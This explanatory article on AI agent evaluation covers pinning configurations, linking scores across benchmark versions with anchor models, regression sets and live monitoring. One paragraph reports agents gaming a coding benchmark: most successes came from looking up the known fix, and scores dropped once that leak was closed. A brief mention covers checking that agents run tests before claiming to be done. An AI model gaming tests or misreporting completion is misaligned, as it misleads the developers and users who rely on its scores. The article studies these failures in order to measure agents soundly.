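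Three hand-picked examples, with one trial under each condition, can't show how common such failures are. The saved pages may also have made the questions easier, since they were collected with the answers in mind. The answer key for the third question is debatable. For the second, the school had already announced its next headmaster, so the correct answer was about to change. Using saved pages keeps the answer key correct, but it means the agent works from outdated information.

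The interface to a model can also change a result. Zhu and colleagues note that a prompt may work through OpenAI's own interface but hit a content filter when the same model runs on Microsoft's Azure service. The blocked request then looks like a failure by the agent in the scores. Providers also accept different formats for describing tools, so a tester who changes provider may have to rewrite the tools.

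Even a folder name can matter. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud service an agent would choose by default. The test ran under a user called "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path, and the agent chose Azure. The testers couldn't tell whether it would have chosen Azure anyway. In another Microsoft test, several models wrote the same application in .NET on Windows but in Python or Node.js on Linux.

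Closing a leak that lets agents find the answers can change scores more than any of this. Cursor, which makes a coding product, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the fix. After Cursor sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because the drops differed (14.1 and 20.7 points), no single correction would convert old scores into new ones.

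A repair can also erase an apparent improvement. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a new model that seemed to beat its predecessor at database tasks. The new model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Much of its lead disappeared when an Anthropic engineer fixed the fault.

### How to link old and new scores

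A tester could apply Zhu and colleagues' rule for harness releases to tests as well, and never compare scores across versions. That is safe, but it means starting again after every revision, which is no use to someone who wants to follow a trend. Keeping the old results usable takes some work before the switch:

1. Record and pin every part that could affect a score. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) lists the random seed, starting state, runtime, tools, memory, clocks and outside services. The operating system, resource limits, grader and analysis code belong on the list too. Automatic updates should be off.
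2. Give each configuration an identifier and write it in every log. *Eval-Prod Drift* (2026) suggests a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the full configuration and that changes if any part of it does. The tester should keep the readable list as well, because the hash shows that something changed but not what.
3. Rerun the old configuration before changing anything. If the score has moved by more than chance would explain, something outside the record has changed, such as a website or the provider's servers.
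4. Run the old and new versions side by side on the same days, so that a bad day at the provider affects both.
5. Include several anchors, which are unchanged models that run on both versions and show how far the new test shifts scores.
6. Change one part at a time where possible. If two parts have to change together, run the missing combinations with at least a few models, as METR did with o3 and as the two-by-two example in the previous section did for a new model and harness.
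7. Choose the number of runs in advance from the known variation between reruns, and publish the uncertainty of the link with the new scores.

METR's figures show how anchors work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an old estimate of 122 minutes, but METR did not re-estimate it in January. Estimates for the four strongest anchors, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, rose by a geometric mean of 27%, which would put Sonnet 4.5 at about 155 minutes on the new test. Bas­ing the conversion on Opus 4.5 alone, which rose least of the four, would give 135 minutes, while using GPT-5, which rose most, would give 189. Averaging all seven models in the table would give 117 minutes, because the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell. Anchors should therefore be close in ability to the models whose scores are being converted.

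More anchors usually help more than more runs. Let σ be the standard deviation of a score between reruns and τ the standard deviation of the true shift from one model to another. With a anchors, each run r times on both versions, the average shift has a standard error of

√((τ² + 2σ²/r)/a).

If σ is 1.5 points, τ is 3 points and three anchors run twice on each version, the standard error is 1.9 points. Doubling the runs reduces it to 1.8, while doubling the anchors, which takes the same number of trials, reduces it to 1.4. Converting one old model's score is less certain, because that model has its own shift. With three anchors, the conversion adds an error of about 3.6 points. These errors build up if the tester revises the test several times and links each version only to the one before.

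Tasks can also serve as anchors. For example, METR could compare models on the 102 tasks it left unchanged. Item-response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model on one scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied it to 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily beyond that. Replacing 5-minute tasks with 25-minute ones would therefore raise the test's difficulty for AI much less than replacing one-hour tasks with five-hour ones, although both replacements make the tasks five times as long.

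### When a full rerun isn't possible

Nobody can rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. METR ran two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on its new tasks before they were withdrawn, although it had to use the old platform. Testers who know a withdrawal date can run the model on a draft of their next test before then. An open model on the tester's own server stays available to link old and new scores, but it soon falls behind the leading models, and METR's results show that the scores of weak and strong models can shift in opposite directions when the test changes.

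Time also limits retesting. METR runs roughly 1,000 trials for each model. These could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation really takes one to two weeks, so retesting all 33 models one after another would take 33 to 66 weeks. Repeating a full set of tests is even less realistic for a harness that changes every few days. A compromise is to run a few anchors at each major revision and save full reruns for changes that clearly affect scores.

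A frozen test can stop matching the product as the product changes. *Eval-Prod Drift* describes a company that uses a software switch to give free users a more concise version of its agent. The tests run with the switch off, so nobody has tested the agent that free users get. In another example, a calendar team renames a field in its tool. The test still uses the old description and passes, while the live agent starts to make faulty calls. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show why a company needs to compare the identifier in its test logs with those in its live logs. If most users are on an untested configuration, the latest score doesn't describe their agent, however carefully the tester has pinned the test setup.

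### Separate sets for new abilities and old ones

Anthropic recommends two sets of tasks. An ability set contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, which leaves room to measure improvement. A regression set contains tasks that it should almost always pass, so a drop in the score means something has broken. As the agent improves, tasks can move from the ability set to the regression set.

Graduating solved tasks from the ability set to the regression set makes earlier scores on the ability set stale. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the developer moves 20 of the solved ones to the regression set. The agent now solves 40 of the remaining 80, so its score falls from 60% to 50% even though the agent hasn't changed. The developer should recalculate earlier scores using only the remaining 80 tasks, which requires each task's result, not just the total.

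A task can also enter the regression set by luck. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will pass it five times in a row 59% of the time. A regression set made from such tasks will soon produce failures even if the product hasn't changed.

A set of ability tests can be too easy or too narrow to show progress. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests measured coding in a single attempt and did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests, which showed the improvement much more clearly.

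### Small checks and live monitoring

Small checks can run far more often than a full benchmark. In September 2026, the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman argued in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* for checks of single actions, such as whether an agent searches the web when someone asks about today's weather, or runs the tests before reporting that it has finished. When one of these checks fails, developers know which behaviour to look at, whereas they may have no idea why a benchmark score dropped by 2 points.

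Passing such checks doesn't mean the agent can complete a whole task, and Mullen and Gunderman recommend them as an addition to full benchmarks. A one-sided check can also push development in the wrong direction. An agent that searches the web for everything would pass the weather check, so Anthropic tests its search feature with both questions that need a search and questions that don't.

*Eval-Prod Drift* proposes continuously sending 20 to 50 simple requests to the live product and comparing the results with those from the test setup. It suggests starting with 20 requests every hour and alerting someone if any result differs. That rule would produce many false alarms. If each live request has a 1% chance of failing at random, at least one of the 20 will fail in 18% of the hourly checks, or about four times a day. Alerting someone only when the same request fails twice in a row would reduce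 this to about one false alarm every three weeks, but it would delay alerts by an hour. Mullen and Gunderman similarly prefer to track pass rates over batches of runs instead of blocking a change after one failure.

Monitoring real use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, such as the fault in spring 2026 that affected Claude Code sessions after an hour's pause. But it reveals them only after users have run into them, and there is usually no answer key for checking the agent's work. Few users complain, and their complaints rarely explain what went wrong. The work also changes from week to week, so a fall in satisfaction might mean that the agent got worse or that people started giving it harder tasks.

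A developer can separate those two explanations by randomly giving some users the old version and others the new one during the same weeks. The two groups then bring similar work, but the comparison takes days or weeks and covers only versions that the developer is willing to release. Anthropic advises turning each fault that users report into a test case. Each added case makes the regression set more like real use, but the set's overall score then needs a new baseline.
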